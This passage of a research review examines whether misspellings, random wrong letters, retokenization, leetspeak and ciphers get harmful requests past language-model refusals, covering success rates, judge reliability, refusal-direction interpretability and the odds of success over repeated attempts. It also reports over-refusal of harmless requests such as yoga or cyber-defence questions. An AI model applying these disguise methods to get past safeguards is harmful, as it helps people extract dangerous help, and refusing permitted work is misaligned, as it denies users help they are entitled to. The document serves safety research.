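Wolf and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced letters at random. They tested OLMo 2 7B Instruct, an open model with ordinary safety training, on 200 requests from AdvBench, another public set of harmful instructions. They classified the answers with Llama Guard 3, a guard classifier. None of the requests got a harmful answer in plain spelling, but 39 of them (19.5 percent) did with eight random characters replaced in each. The margin of error is roughly five points either way.

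Eight wrong characters are a lot for a short request, amounting to one in ten if the request has 80 characters. When Wolf and colleagues made the same number of replacements in harmless instructions, the word overlap between the model's new answers and its original ones fell by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model may therefore have misread some of the harmful requests too. The researchers report only the share of harmful answers, so the remaining 80.5 percent could include answers to misread requests as well as refusals.

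The same model and requests also provide a comparison with retokenization, which leaves the spelling alone.

| Change to the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Eight random wrong characters | 19.5% |
| Random retokenization, 21 to 40 extra tokens | 22.8% |
| Retokenization chosen by a search against the model | 40.0% |

Random retokenization reduced refusals about as much as the wrong letters did, so unfamiliar tokens alone can make refusals fail at this rate. This doesn't prove that tokens explain the effect of misspelling, because the two conditions did not change the input equally. Eight wrong characters probably add fewer than 21 tokens, and if so, the changed letters must also reduce refusals in some other way.

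The search in the last row tries many tokenizations and keeps the one most likely to draw out a harmful answer, so the row is not a fair measure of a single attempt. The search also worked on Llama 3.2 3B, not just OLMo, leading to harmful answers 39.4 percent of the time on AdvBench requests and 32.4 percent on requests from a different collection.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) measured six deliberate attacks on Llama 2 7B. The model gave harmful answers to 1 percent of plain requests and to an average of 14.2 percent under attack. The rates for individual attacks ranged from 1.1 percent to 58 percent, with the highest from an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request. Eight random wrong letters had a larger effect on OLMo 2 than most of these attacks had on Llama 2, though the comparison is rough because the models, requests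 and judges differ.

Random letters had a much larger effect than heavy typos, possibly because OLMo 2 has weaker safety training than the three models that David and colleagues tested. OLMo 2 also started from a rate of zero, so the rate could only rise. Mismatched generalization may also explain the difference, since wrong-key typos are probably more common in safety training data than arbitrary wrong letters. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations, because each used only one kind of wrong letter.

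Training can remove most of the effect. Wolf and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 2 on retokenized requests, and these versions gave harmful answers to at most 1 percent of the requests with wrong letters.

### Misspelling among twenty styles

These experiments on small models provide little evidence about commercial chatbots. The best evidence on those comes from *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026), an audit that tested 17 systems on all 20 SORRY-Bench styles. Nine were separate models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The other eight were four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, each tested with and without written reasoning before the answer. SORRY-Bench's own judge scored the answers.

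The audit groups the styles into families. It puts misspelling in the writing styles family and gives no separate figure for it. The table shows how often seven of the systems fulfilled the requests.

| Model | Plain requests | Six writing styles | Five persuasion styles | Four ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 19.3% | 17.0% | 4.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2% | 19.9% | 45.1% | 0.8% |
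| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2% | 23.6% | 47.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.1% | 24.1% | 82.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.2% | 34.2% | 88.4% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6% | 39.0% | 88.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 58.6% | 61.9% | 97.1% | 0.9% |

For GPT-5.5, one can work out a little more. Its worst style of all 20 was slang, at 26.1 percent, so its rate for misspelled requests can't have been higher than that. Removing slang from the average for the writing styles leaves a figure for the other five, one of which is misspelling:

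(6 × 19.3 − 26.1) / 5 = 17.9 percent

That is less than one point above the rate for plain requests. Misspelling could still have had an effect if another style, such as technical terms, lowered the rate and cancelled it out. If the other styles made no difference and misspelling caused the entire remaining rise, GPT-5.5 would have fulfilled about 22 percent of misspelled requests, compared with 17 percent of plain ones. The same reasoning gives about 26 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, increases of about 2 and 10 points, though these two figures also attribute to misspelling any rise that slang caused. All three figures are illustrations rather than measurements, but they suggest that misspelling is unlikely to have a large effect on these systems.

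Persuasion raised fulfillment rates far more than any change of writing style for every model in the table except GPT-5.5. An appeal to logic raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 23.2 to 58.5 percent. A model that resists misspelled requests can therefore still fulfill a correctly spelled one that uses persuasion.

The writing styles weakened refusals more in the small models than in the commercial ones. The failure rate rose by 11 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B and by at most 2.3 points for the commercial models. This conflicts with the warning that more capable models would be easier to fool with unusual text. But the comparison is not a clean test of that warning, because commercial developers may also do more safety training and several of the writing styles don't affect spelling.

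Some of GPT-5.5's apparent refusals may come from outside the model. In Latif and colleagues' separate test of plain SORRY-Bench requests, 54 of GPT-5.5's 440 answers were empty, and OpenAI's systems blocked another 37 requests. The researchers counted all 91 as safe. A spelling change that avoided or triggered such a filter would change the measured refusal rate even if the model behaved the same way.

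The choice of judge also matters more than most of the differences between styles. When GPT-5.5 was given plain requests, SORRY-Bench's judge counted 17 percent as fulfilled, while a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated only 3.4 percent of the answers unsafe. The ranking of the models also depends on the judge. Qwen2.5 1.5B did better than all three commercial systems when scored by SORRY-Bench's judge, but worse when scored by Claude Haiku 4.5. Results for two spellings can therefore be compared only if the same judge scored both.

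Results can differ slightly even when the requests stay the same. Latif and colleagues ran one version of the open model OLMo 3 twice on the same plain requests, with settings that should always pick the most probable token. Only 63 percent of its answers to SORRY-Bench were identical, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the computation. The fulfillment rate was 14.2 percent in one run and 14.7 percent in the other, and the unsafe rate was 3.0 and 3.9 percent. A difference as small as the one-point difference for GPT-5.5 could therefore arise without any change to the requests. The typo experiment did not include a second run of the plain requests, so some of its 27 switched decisions might also have switched without the typos.

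### Leetspeak and ciphers

Maddula's leetspeak results showed that a strong disguise can lower the unsafe response rate just by making requests hard to read. This may also explain the very low rates for ciphers in the 2026 audit, which are even harder to interpret because of how the answers were scored. Latif and colleagues assumed that models would reply in the same cipher as the request, so they ran every answer to a ciphered request through a decoder before judging it. If a model understood the request but replied in ordinary English, the decoder turned its answer into nonsense, which the judge counts as a failure to fulfil the request. Under the three-letter alphabet shift, for example, "penguin" would become "mbkdrfk". The 0.8 percent rate for the two Claude models could therefore reflect refusals, failures to decode the request, or harmful answers in plain English that the decoder garbled.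 The researchers caution that low scores on ciphers don't establish refusal.

A cipher can also raise the unsafe response rate, as the alphabet shift did for GPT-4o in 2024. Together, the results fit the prediction that moderate disguises are the most dangerous. Light typos changed the rate little, random wrong letters raised it from 0 to 19.5 percent in one model, and dense leetspeak lowered it in others. But these results come from different models, requests and judges. A proper test of the prediction would measure a single model's unsafe response rate from plain spelling through to unreadable text, and none of these studies reports that.

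### Measured effects and missing tests

The table lists the main results roughly from the mildest distortion to the most severe. Rates in different rows are not comparable because the judges count different things.

| Distortion | Models | Harmful requests | Judge | Plain spelling | Distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About three typos per message (David and colleagues) | Three small open models | 49 per model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | About 3% of decisions switched, in either direction |
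| Typo in every second word (David and colleagues) | Three small open models | 49 per model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | About 15% of decisions switched, in either direction |
| Misspelling and four other writing styles (Latif and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 440 per style | SORRY-Bench judge | 17.0% fulfilled | 17.9% on average |
| Slang, for comparison (Latif and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 440 | SORRY-Bench judge | 17.0% fulfilled | 26.1% |
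| Eight random wrong characters (Wolf and colleagues) | OLMo 2 7B | 200 | Llama Guard 3 | 0% harmful | 19.5% |
| Random retokenization (Wolf and colleagues) | OLMo 2 7B | 200 | Llama Guard 3 | 0% harmful | 22.8% |
| Leetspeak with emoji (Maddula) | Five small open models | About 1,500 answers in all | Automated judge | 22.9% harmful | 2.4%, with 36.5% misread |
| Four ciphers (Latif and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 440 per cipher | SORRY-Bench judge | 17.0% fulfilled | 4.7% on average |

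None of these studies separately tests internal scrambling (the "typoglycemia" of the 2003 text), swaps of two neighbouring letters, or look-alike characters. The typo and wrong-letter experiments replaced characters and never moved them. Their results can't be assumed to apply to scrambling, because scrambling keeps every letter of the word and leading models have been able to read scrambled text well since 2023. Such models can almost always read the request, so whether the disguise works depends almost entirely on whether they still refuse.

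The results also don't cover the newest commercial models. The audit tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which all have successors, and its figures for them combine misspelling with other styles. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra combines disguised and manipulative cyberattack prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the model refuses misspelled requests.

Researchers could test scrambling directly without much difficulty by sending each request in three versions: in plain spelling, with the inner letters of its words moved, and with the same number of letters replaced. They would send the plain version twice to measure how often answers change by chance. They would also send harmless requests with the same distortions to check whether the model refuses anything odd. The judge would need to record misreadings separately from refusals.

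## Why a model can understand a request and still not refuse it

To refuse a disguised request, a model has to work out the words, recognize that the request is harmful, and start its answer with a refusal. A harmful answer shows that the model understood the request, but not why it failed to refuse. Researchers can look for the cause in open-weight models, whose hidden states they can measure and change.

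### The refusal direction

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in this space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the hidden states just after each instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

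r = (mean hidden state for harmful instructions) − (mean hidden state for harmless instructions)

This gives a candidate for every layer and token position examined. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. If the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), then r, the difference between them, is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A hidden state's score, or how far it lies along r, is 3 times its first number plus 4 times its second, all divided by 5. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. A harmless request at (2, 1) scores 2. Adding r moves it to (5, 5), which scores 7, so it now looks harmful along this direction. Removing the direction instead moves the request to (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0, and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged.

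Arditi and colleagues tested the effects of removing and adding the direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models give unsafe answers to many harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

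Later work shows that "the refusal direction" is a simplification, though a useful one for experiments. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differ, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that families of directions can control refusal.

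### Recognizing harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions in their hidden states. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn. When the model answered a harmful request, its hidden state at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt it resembled those for harmless requests that the model answered. A model can thus represent a request as harmful and still comply.

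Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two directions do different things by asking models if a harmless instruction could cause harm. The models answered "Certainly" (yes) or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually did not, even though that direction makes models refuse harmless instructions.

Disguises can weaken either signal or both. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B during successful attacks. Giving the model a persona to play lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Rewording the request lowered the harmfulness signal instead, while the refusal signal remained. Hiding the request in computer code lowered both, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one, though the harmfulness signal partly returned as the model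 wrote its answer. Code is the closest of these disguises to a misspelling, but it changes far more than the letters of a word.

The mismatched generalization explanation depends on understanding coming mainly from pretraining and refusal from later training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested a version of this in OLMo 3 7B by following the refusal direction and the directions that represent moral content through training. Pretraining formed the moral directions, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the pretrained model. This is above the 0.07 or less expected from unrelated directions, but low enough to mean that later training built most of the refusal direction.

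Reblitz-Richardson also copied parts of the hidden states between 42 matched pairs of requests and found that about three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions. Refusal depended on a narrower signal of harm. This fits the assumption that a model can understand more about a request than it uses when deciding whether to refuse. But the same kind of test suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B draws on moral content more broadly. All the requests also had normal spelling.

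### Refusal and topic in retokenized requests

Wolf and colleagues tested whether the refusal signal fails when a model receives a request in unfamiliar tokens. Using normally tokenized prompts, they trained two probes on the hidden states of OLMo 2 7B Instruct at the last token before its answer. The refusal probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the topic probe sorts harmful prompts into six topics, such as fraud or misinformation. They then applied both probes, unchanged, to 63 other harmful requests.

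| Tokenization of the request | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 (63 of 63) | 0.762 (48 of 63) |
| Random, with as many extra tokens as the chosen ones | 0.603 (38 of 63) | 0.571 (36 of 63) |
| Chosen because it weakens refusal | 0.317 (20 of 63) | 0.587 (37 of 63) |

Always guessing the most common topic would give a topic accuracy of 0.35. Random retokenization lowered both accuracies, so unfamiliar tokens made the hidden states harder to decode overall. Compared with random retokenization, the chosen tokenizations roughly halved the refusal probe's accuracy but changed topic accuracy by only one request. Weaker refusal is therefore not just a side effect of losing information about the text.

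An earlier version of the experiment also tested the reverse. With tokenizations chosen to hide the topic, the topic probe failed on 36 of the 49 requests it had previously classified correctly. The refusal probe was still right on 57 of all 63 requests, so either signal can fail while the other largely survives.

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Wolf and colleagues therefore took 80 requests that the model had answered unsafely under a chosen tokenization and added the refusal direction to the hidden states. The model then refused 78.7 percent of them, and its unsafe response rate fell to 5 percent. Adding a random direction of the same length produced no refusals and left the unsafe response rate at 92.5 percent. The part of the model that turns a refusal signal into a refusal still worked, but the retokenized requests had not activated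 it.

The steering result is weaker evidence about whether the model recognized harm, because adding the same direction also made it refuse 55 percent of harmless prompts. Some of the 80 failures may also not have been real failures. A person checked 56 answers that the guard classifier had marked unsafe in an earlier run, and only 39 contained harmful help.

The probes also don't show whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and still didn't refuse. They read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model encodes refusal but not harmfulness. Showing that the model identified the topic wouldn't show that it recognized the harm, because a question about locks has the same topic whether a burglar or a homeowner asks it.

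Wolf and colleagues found that a newly fitted probe did no better, and they argue from this that the refusal signal was missing, not just encoded in a different direction. But they fitted the probe to the same model's hidden states for normally tokenized prompts, so it couldn't have learned a different direction.

The probing and steering experiments used only one model, with seven billion parameters, and never changed the spelling of requests. Misspellings also led this model to answer harmful requests, and training on retokenized text nearly eliminated that effect. Misspelling and retokenization may therefore weaken refusals for the same reason, but the experiments did not test this by probing the model on misspelled requests.

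### Leetspeak: recoverable but unused

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) reports the closest experiment with changed spelling. Ten open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters received 200 harmful requests in English and in leetspeak. Another model sorted the responses into refusals, on-topic answers, off-topic text and unusable text.

| Model | Refused, plain English | Refused, leetspeak | Neither refused nor answered, leetspeak |
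|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 89% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 88% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 78% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 46% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 16% | 84% |
| Mean of all ten | 98% | 48% | 52% |

Leetspeak halved the average refusal rate, but almost none of the lost refusals became answers to the request. On-topic answers fell from 2.0 percent of all responses in plain English to 0.4 percent in leetspeak. Mismatched generalization, at least in its simple form, predicts harmful answers here, but these models mostly wrote about something else.

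Some models could still identify what the rewritten requests meant. Bin Safi also tested Arabic and Hindi requests rewritten in Latin characters, and gave some of the models a multiple-choice test with four similar meanings for each rewritten request. The test used the probabilities that a model assigned to the four answer letters, so the model could not refuse. Qwen3 4B identified the meaning of 78.5 percent of the Arabic requests written in Latin letters and digits, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, but refused only 5 percent of them. In all 12 valid combinations of model and writing system, including some with leetspeak, models identified the meaning more often than they refused or answered the request, by 22 to 80.5 percentage points.

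Choosing among four meanings is easier than reading a text without help, so part of this gap may come from the test. But in 11 of 15 combinations, models also refused more when they first rewrote a request in normal script and then answered their own version. The models could recover the meaning but often didn't when they answered directly. Bin Safi concludes that the failure occurs before the refusal mechanism activates.

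The two models that read leetspeak best responded differently when Bin Safi removed the English refusal direction. Gemma 2 9B complied with 12 of the 41 leetspeak requests it had previously refused, while Llama 3.2 3B complied with none of the 46 it had refused. The same removal reversed 22 to 30 percent of Llama's refusals of plain English prompts. These models seem to refuse leetspeak partly through a signal that the English direction doesn't capture, so a weak signal along that direction doesn't prove that a model will comply with a misspelled request.

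### Dependence on particular words

A model's refusals may also depend on recognizing particular words. Misspelling one of those words could then prevent a refusal, even if the model can still work out the request from the rest of the sentence.

Requests for help with cyber defence are a natural test because defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 30.5 percent of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others.

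This is a correlation across different requests. Students who used these words may also have been asking for riskier things, and the models refused some kinds of task far more often than others. The listed words and claims of authorization together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole request predicted them much better. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models respond to how close a request is in meaning to harmful requests, rather than simply matching keywords.

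However, the prediction test slightly understates how strong a cue the keywords are. The refusal rates imply that only about 5 percent of requests contained a listed word, so even a strong cue could predict few refusals. About seven in eight refusals must have come from requests without one.

In an experiment on child safety, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026, *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*) gave six models 75 requests for films or television series, along with a note that the user was a teenager. They then replaced one neutral adjective, such as "popular", with "explicit" or "naughty", and had another model judge whether the recommendations suited a teenager.

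| Model | Unsuitable answers, original | With "explicit" | With "naughty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80% | 47% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 59% | 16% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 45% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33% | 91% | 93% |

Two other open-weight models also improved when the harm-associated word appeared. Claude Haiku 4.5's improvement could be chance, and Gemini 3 Flash became much less safe. The word clearly made a difference, but it also changed the request. Asking for an explicit film is different from asking for a popular one, so a model that understood both requests perfectly might still respond to them differently.

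Misra and colleagues then copied the hidden state of the changed word between the two versions of a request in two open-weight models. This changed the answers only when done in early layers, and they take this as a sign that the models react to the word itself. But copying in later layers may have little effect because attention has already passed information from the word to later tokens.

Better evidence comes from replacing a word with a synonym. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one influential word with a harmless-sounding synonym in each of a set of harmless requests that eight open-weight models had wrongly refused. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2. On harmful requests for which they could find such a synonym, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points. Adding an unrelated alarming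 word to the end of harmful requests that the models had sometimes answered raised refusals by 10 to 49 points.

Wording affects whether a model refuses, but it is only part of the cause. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming words, using 120 requests of each kind. In its statistical model, harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167, and alarming words multiplied them by about 9. The requests came from different public collections, so other differences between them may have affected these figures.

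These experiments tested what happens when a word is present, absent or replaced, but none of them misspelled it. A model may still represent a misspelled word in its hidden states. In Qwen3.5 4B, Zhang and colleagues found that feed-forward networks in late layers produced most of an alarming word's effect on refusal. Other models can rebuild many misspelled words by their middle layers. If Qwen does the same, a misspelled alarming word could still cause a refusal.

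### Mild, medium and heavy distortion

Both explanations predict that refusal can weaken when spelling changes, but they differ in which changes should matter.

| Distortion | If safety training doesn't extend to unusual text | If refusal depends on particular words |
|---|---|---|
| Mild: a few ordinary typos | Little change, because safety training probably included typos | Little change unless a typo hides an important word |
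| Medium: readable but rare spellings | More harmful answers, even if the alarming words are intact | More harmful answers only if the alarming words are distorted |
| Heavy: the model can barely read the text | Few harmful answers and many misreadings | Few harmful answers and many misreadings |

Light typos had a small and roughly balanced effect in the experiment by David and colleagues, which fits both columns for mild distortion. The figures combine typos in all kinds of words, so they can't show whether a typo in an alarming word matters more.

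The two explanations differ most at medium distortion. The random wrong letters that led OLMo 2 to answer harmful requests could have worked by making the whole request look unusual or by damaging a few important words. Retokenization doesn't separate these possibilities either, because it can split an alarming word into pieces that the model combines poorly. The topic probe might still identify the topic from the other words.

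A direct test would compare two versions of a request, one with only the alarming words distorted and the other with only the remaining words distorted, with the same number of changed letters and added tokens in each. Refusal should weaken only in the first version if it depends on particular words, and in both if unusual text is the problem. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

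Replacing an influential word with a synonym lowered refusal of harmful requests by at most 23 points, while leetspeak lowered it by 82 points in Qwen3 8B. Losing a single word is unlikely to account for a drop that large, though the comparison is rough because leetspeak disguises many words at once and a synonym keeps most of the meaning. Most of the refusals lost to leetspeak were also replaced by off-topic text, so misreading explains them better than either of the table's explanations for medium distortion.

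The explanations may also overlap. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that safety training can tie refusal to harmless parts of the training requests, so that a model later refuses a question about legally retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet. If safety training teaches a model to respond to familiar wording of any kind, dependence on words is one way its refusals fail to generalize.

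Heavily distorted requests can't show which of the two explanations is right, because a model that can't read a request can neither recognize its words nor answer it. But text that one model can't read may be only moderately hard for another. In Bin Safi's experiment, Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the ten models, refused 74 percent of harmful Arabic requests written in Latin characters, more than any other model. It also gave on-topic answers to 14 percent and specific harmful help for 4 percent, both the highest rates for that script.

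## What a refusal rate leaves out: the quality of the answer and repeated attempts

A refusal rate counts a vague or mistaken answer the same as a useful one, which makes disguised spelling look more dangerous than it is. The rate also usually covers only one attempt at each request. A person who gets a refusal can change the spelling and try again, so a single-attempt rate makes disguised spelling look safer than it is.

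### Willingness and quality

An early study reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43 percent of the time. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. Their test, StrongREJECT, scores a model's willingness to answer together with the quality of the answer.

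The test has 313 harmful requests with checkable answers, which a person with internet access could find within an hour. A language model acts as the judge. It decides whether each answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 3 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or 0.375. A refusal scores 0, and so does garbled text with the lowest rating on both scales.

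To check the judge, five people rated 1,361 answers from four models on the same scale. Searching for stock refusal phrases overrated the answers by an average of 0.48, almost half the scale. A language model that only classified answers as refusals or non-refusals overrated them by 0.35, and StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of the 17 methods in the sample had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so methods that ranked higher in the phrase search tended to rank lower with people. StrongREJECT's ranking had a correlation of 0.85.

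Souly and colleagues suspected that methods that reduce refusals also reduce a model's ability. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a poor score may reflect either unwillingness or inability, so they ran two experiments in which willingness was not an issue. In one, they applied 37 methods to harmful requests and gave the altered requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. In the other, they applied the same methods to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the methods that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to cause the largest drop in quality or accuracy.

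Part of that link may come from how they counted refusals for this comparison, using the same search for stock phrases. That search counts nonsense as willingness, so a disguise that merely confuses models would seem to lower both refusal and ability. The most effective methods were exceptions to the pattern. They had a second language model reword the request or argue for it in fluent prose, which lowered refusal and still produced useful answers.

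### The cost of a disguise in stronger models

If disguises lower ability because the model struggles to read them, the cost should shrink as models become better readers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this at Anthropic in May 2026. They gave five Claude models harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, under 28 disguises and framings. Nineteen of these used some kind of cipher or encoding, and the rest relied on other methods, such as role-play. The researchers phrased each question in ten ways and kept the phrasing with the highest accuracy, so the results describe a user who has found a good way to ask. Their main measure is the relative loss:

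loss = 1 − (accuracy under the disguise / accuracy on the plain question)

Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost an average of 7.7 percent, or 7.1 percentage points.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, disguised | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
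| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biology knowledge (WMDP Bio) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology (VCT Text) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning problems (CloningScenarios) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Two thirds of the points that Opus 4.6 lost came from the cloning problems, which are long and take many steps. On the other four tests it lost an average of 2.9 points. Even with disguised questions, it was more accurate on all five tests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 was with plain ones.

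The more capable models handled leetspeak so well that Zhu and colleagues call it effectively solved, along with Morse code, though a few elaborate ciphers still hurt every model's performance. The small models in Maddula's experiment had much more trouble with leetspeak. A strong model that answers a harmful request in leetspeak will probably answer it about as well as it would in plain spelling.

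The losses seem to come largely from trouble decoding the text. In a sample of transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding correlated with success at the task (0.79). Disguises that added more tokens to the input also caused larger losses, but how unusual the text was did not predict the loss. Ordinary typos add few tokens, so on this evidence they should reduce a strong model's performance very little, although none of the 28 disguises used typos or scrambled words.

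The disguises lowered scores more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on graduate-level science and 12.0 percent on biology knowledge. In a preliminary test on long research tasks, nine of the disguises lowered the score of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 percent. Disguise may therefore still hinder someone who wants a model to carry out a whole project. The findings are also limited because Zhu and colleagues tested only one developer's models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. They recommend that developers not rely on a loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe. All the models they tested have successors, which lose even less if the trend has continued.

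### Refusing a question or withholding an answer

A refusal rate can also give a model credit for refusing a request it could safely fulfill. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, asked five 2024 models to decode short texts in cipher. Some of the texts were harmless, some were harmful questions, and some were the opening words of a harmful answer. A model can safely decode a harmful question because decoding doesn't answer it, but safety training should prevent the model from writing out a harmful answer.

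Only three of the models could decode much. The table shows how often they reproduced the text exactly when the cipher was a simple alphabet shift.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful questions | Openings of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 76% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 30% | 51% |

All three models held back more on the questions than on the answers, though Maskey and colleagues consider the reverse desirable. GPT-4o reproduced the openings of harmful answers more often than it reproduced harmless text. Across the four easiest ciphers, GPT-4o mini held back about equally on both, while the other two models still held back more on questions. Maskey and colleagues conclude that safety training favours one kind of protection over the other.

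The experiment measures either kind only roughly. An inexact copy may be a decoding error rather than a refusal, and the harmful texts differed from the harmless ones in length and style. The openings were also too short to contain much usable information, so a model that copied one might still have refused to write the rest. But the results show that a model can refuse a safe task because the disguised text mentions something harmful, which would count as a success in a test that measures only refusals.

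### The chance of at least one harmful answer

Random misspelling produces a different text each time, and most chatbots also choose their words partly at random. A request that a model refuses once may therefore get an answer later. Suppose that a request has a probability *p* of drawing a harmful answer on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that none of N attempts succeeds is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the probability of at least one harmful answer is

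1 − (1 − p)^N

Requests differ in how firmly a model refuses them. For a test set of K requests with individual rates p₁ to p_K, the expected share that draws at least one harmful answer is the average of this expression:

share after N attempts = (1/K) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

The average rate for one attempt is not enough to calculate this share. In each row of the table, 1 percent of single attempts succeed.

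| How the rates vary | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Rates spread evenly from 0 to 2% | 1% | 9.4% | 57% | 95% |
| Half the requests at 2%, half at 0 | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| One request in 100 always answered, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If every request has a 1 percent chance of drawing a harmful answer on each independent attempt, 63 percent of requests will be expected to have drawn at least one after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). If half the requests have a 2 percent chance and the other half have none, the average is still 1 percent, but the expected share after 100 attempts is 43 percent (half of 1 − 0.98^100), and it can never exceed 50 percent. For a given average, the share grows fastest when every request has the same rate. When some requests draw harmful answers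 much more often than others, many of the extra successes are repeats on requests that have already drawn one.

This matters for the single-attempt rates that most studies of misspelling report. When Wolf and colleagues put random wrong letters into harmful requests, OLMo 2 gave harmful answers to 19.5 percent of them. If every request had a 19.5 percent chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, 89 percent would get at least one in ten attempts with new random letters. If about one fifth of the requests always got a harmful answer and the others never did, the share would stay at 19.5 percent. Trying each request only once can't show which case is closer to the truth.

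### Random spelling in repeated tests

Studies of repeated random misspelling have found large increases in harmful answers, mostly on models from 2024 or small open-weight ones. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested 17 open models with 25 random variations of each harmful request. Small random changes to the characters raised the share of requests with a harmful answer by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points in safety-trained models from the Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 families. The increase came entirely from the changed text, because the models always output the most probable next token and would have given the same answer each time to an unchanged request. Larger models tended to be safer, but not in every family.

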